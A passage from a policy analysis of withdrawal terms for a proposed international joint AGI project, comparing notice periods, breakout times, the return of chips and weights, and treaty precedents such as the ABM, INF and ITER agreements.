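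In July 2026, Finke recommended a notice period of four months. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, has acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data center for them. Members need to be free of the limit before that data center lets the outsider catch up, so Finke sets the notice period to match the fastest build so far, which took xAI four months. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

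The two periods differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Finke wants a member to be able to react to an outsider, which a long notice period would hinder, while MIRI wants time to disarm the member that is leaving. MIRI's purpose fits a running joint project better, because the project's members are not holding back their own AI development and an outsider's new data center gives them little reason to leave.

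### What a joint project would have to add

A notice period adds less warning time than its full length, because the departing state can use the period to prepare. A state that seized 253,000 H100 equivalents without warning would need about 14 months to train its first model, under the invented schedule given above for such a state. The table assumes that the project keeps control of the machines until the notice period ends.

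| Exit terms | Months of notice | Months from exit to first model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Short notice | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Long notice, research access continues | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Long notice, research access ends at once | 12 | 13 | 25 |

During a long notice period, the state could recruit its team, collect its data and run its experiments on the project's own computers. Cutting off the state's research access on the day it gave notice would prevent the experiments and add four months to its schedule. If the project also removed the chips, the schedule would have no end date until the state found other chips. But a state that seized the site on the day it gave notice would return to the schedule in the first row.

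The law on returning equipment is fairly clear, but it doesn't ensure that a departing state will hand the chips over. Under the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty frees a state from future duties but doesn't cancel existing rights, so the project would still own its chips. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters of nuclear equipment to reserve a right to demand it back from customers that abandon their inspection agreements.

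Brexit shows that equipment can move during a notice period if the departing state cooperates. Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the European Union. In January 2018 the EU decided to move a backup control center for its Galileo navigation satellites from England to Spain. Although Britain had helped pay for Galileo, it lost access to the system's encrypted signal. But it had no plan to seize the control center, and the satellites were out of its reach.

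Duties on staff are harder to enforce. A project could require employees to wait a year before working for a departing government. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British staff not to work for competitors for a year. But California generally refuses to enforce such agreements, and a departing state's parliament could release its own citizens from them. The treaty should also say explicitly that secrecy duties survive an exit, since a state could otherwise argue that leaving had ended them.

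The remaining members can enforce some exit terms without the leaver's help. They can cancel its shares, end its access to the model, stop its chip deliveries and keep any deposit it placed abroad. These are the terms to rely on, though they affect some leavers more than others. Forethought's eight smaller founders would lose an average of just under 2% of the equity each, which might deter a government leaving over a lost vote but would hardly deter one that expected to build AGI alone.

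### The price of joining

Terms that make leaving slow also make joining less attractive. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do about most subjects, and therefore to prefer agreements they can plausibly leave. If an agreement restricts their freedom too much, they are more likely to break it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that AI poses a diffuse and uncertain danger to the US and China, whereas a deal that let either country cripple the other's economy would create a concrete one. A middle-sized state would face the same choice in a joint project. It might escape a vague future dependence on foreign AI by accepting a definite dependence on its largest partner and a penalty for leaving.

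The benefits that attract members also make them more dangerous if they leave. Friedman finds this problem in Plan A, where access to algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive to China but probably unacceptable to Washington. In a joint project, members will want data centers at home, senior posts for their researchers and perhaps a copy of the weights, all of which shorten breakout time.

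The risk of accepting strict exit terms depends partly on who can change them later. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council starts with only the US and China, and the two can amend the agreement between themselves. A small member that disliked an amendment could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same twelve months' notice but a council of 15 states, ten of them elected, and lets any party block an amendment. A small state could accept strict exit terms more safely under that version, because it could stop larger partners from making them stricter after it joined.

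MIRI's proposal also makes strict terms easier to accept by worsening the alternative. It bans outsiders from having large chip clusters too, so a state gains no freedom by staying out. This works only if the US and China enforce the ban together. The nine founders in Forethought's proposal could not impose such a ban on China, and a middle-sized state that disliked their terms could look for a better offer elsewhere.

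Exit terms will probably matter to prospective members. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that a deal like Plan A will fail or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6.7% a year, or 29% over the first five years. The estimate is a judgment about an agreement between the US and China, and a joint project among allies might well last longer, but a government would still be taking a large risk if it signed on the assumption that nobody would ever leave.

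If the whole project were collapsing, strict exit terms would hurt the members that obeyed them. A state that spent its notice year dismantling data centers would be disarming while its neighbors seized the ones on their own territory. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership has fallen below the number needed to bring it into force, so the convention offers little help. Drafters could add a clause that cancels the duty to disarm once members with, say, a third of the compute have given notice.

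The objection is therefore strong against terms that bind only the small members or that the largest member can rewrite. It is weaker against terms that take away a departing state's shares and access, since a state that leaves can hardly expect to keep the benefits of membership.

### When the largest member leaves

Few exit terms could slow the US. About 12 million H100 equivalents are in the US, so under MIRI's draft it would have to remove or disable around a million a month for a year if it left. China, the only other initial member of the council, would do much of the checking. A US government that had decided to race would be unlikely to agree to that, and it could also veto any Security Council sanctions.

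The US has generally given the notice treaties require and used the time to prepare. In December 2001 it gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Two days after the exit took effect, it began building silos for missile interceptors in Alaska. In February 2019 it gave notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russian violations, and suspended its obligations at the same time. Sixteen days after leaving, it tested a missile the treaty had banned.

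Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the INF limits either. That treaty had only two main parties, so one departure ended it. A joint project that lost the US would still have eight founders and up to half its computers, but it would need new management and new voting rules. Without the American 52%, the eight would hold only 15 of the remaining 48 percentage points of equity. They couldn't decide anything without outside support unless companies, whose shares carry no votes, had bought most of the other 33. The founders could avoid this by writing the succession rules into the original treaty.

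The Vienna Convention gives the remaining members a legal tool that Forethought's voting rules do not. If a state commits a material breach, such as leaving unlawfully, the other parties can agree unanimously, without the offender's vote, to suspend or end the treaty in their relations with it. They would have no such right if the state left lawfully. The US might reply that the project's own enforcement rules take priority, and it would lose little from suspension or termination if it wanted to leave anyway.

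A large host has accepted a stricter rule at least once. The agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, lets members withdraw only after ten years, and those that leave still owe their share of the construction costs. The European Union, which is the host and largest contributor, has no right to withdraw. But a fusion experiment gives its host no military advantage worth leaving for, and Washington would be unlikely to accept such a rule for AGI.

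### The case for an easy exit

Some members may need to leave because the project has become a threat to them. Finke warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member. If the US used its majority to turn the project's models against its partners, for instance to spy on them, a founder that couldn't leave would have to keep paying for the system that was harming it.

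The threat to leave protects a member only if its departure would hurt the project. By the square-root rule, a founder with 6% of the compute would slow the project by about 3% if it left, a loss of about 11 days of progress a year. If all eight smaller founders left together with their half of the machines, the project would lose three and a half months of progress a year. Six of them could also unlock the weights without the US if the plan for dividing the key worked.

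A treaty could make it slow for one member to leave alone but quick for a large group to leave together. For example, if six founders agreed that another had abused the project, they could leave at once with the machines they host. Their breakout time would be close to zero, but a credible check on the US requires accepting that. Six governments are less likely than one to act recklessly, though they could be wrong about the abuse. The US might also refuse to sign such a treaty.

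Easy exit terms can also give the other members more warning. A state that feels trapped may start a secret program instead of leaving openly, and Gan's example assumes that inspectors take 18 months on average to find one. But easy terms will tempt some members to leave when they would otherwise have stayed, and nobody has estimated which effect is larger.

Hearing members' complaints fairly would remove some of their reasons to leave. MIRI's draft requires a state to acknowledge another's complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A joint project could adopt similar deadlines and let small members appeal to a panel that the US doesn't control.

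Exit terms can differ between members. A founder that left with 6% of the chips and no weights would work at about a quarter of the joint project's speed and fall nearly nine months further behind each year, so its partners could let it leave after four months with little risk. Strict terms should apply to members that host a large share of the machines or hold a usable copy of the weights. A government that found those terms too harsh could join on easier ones by hosting less.
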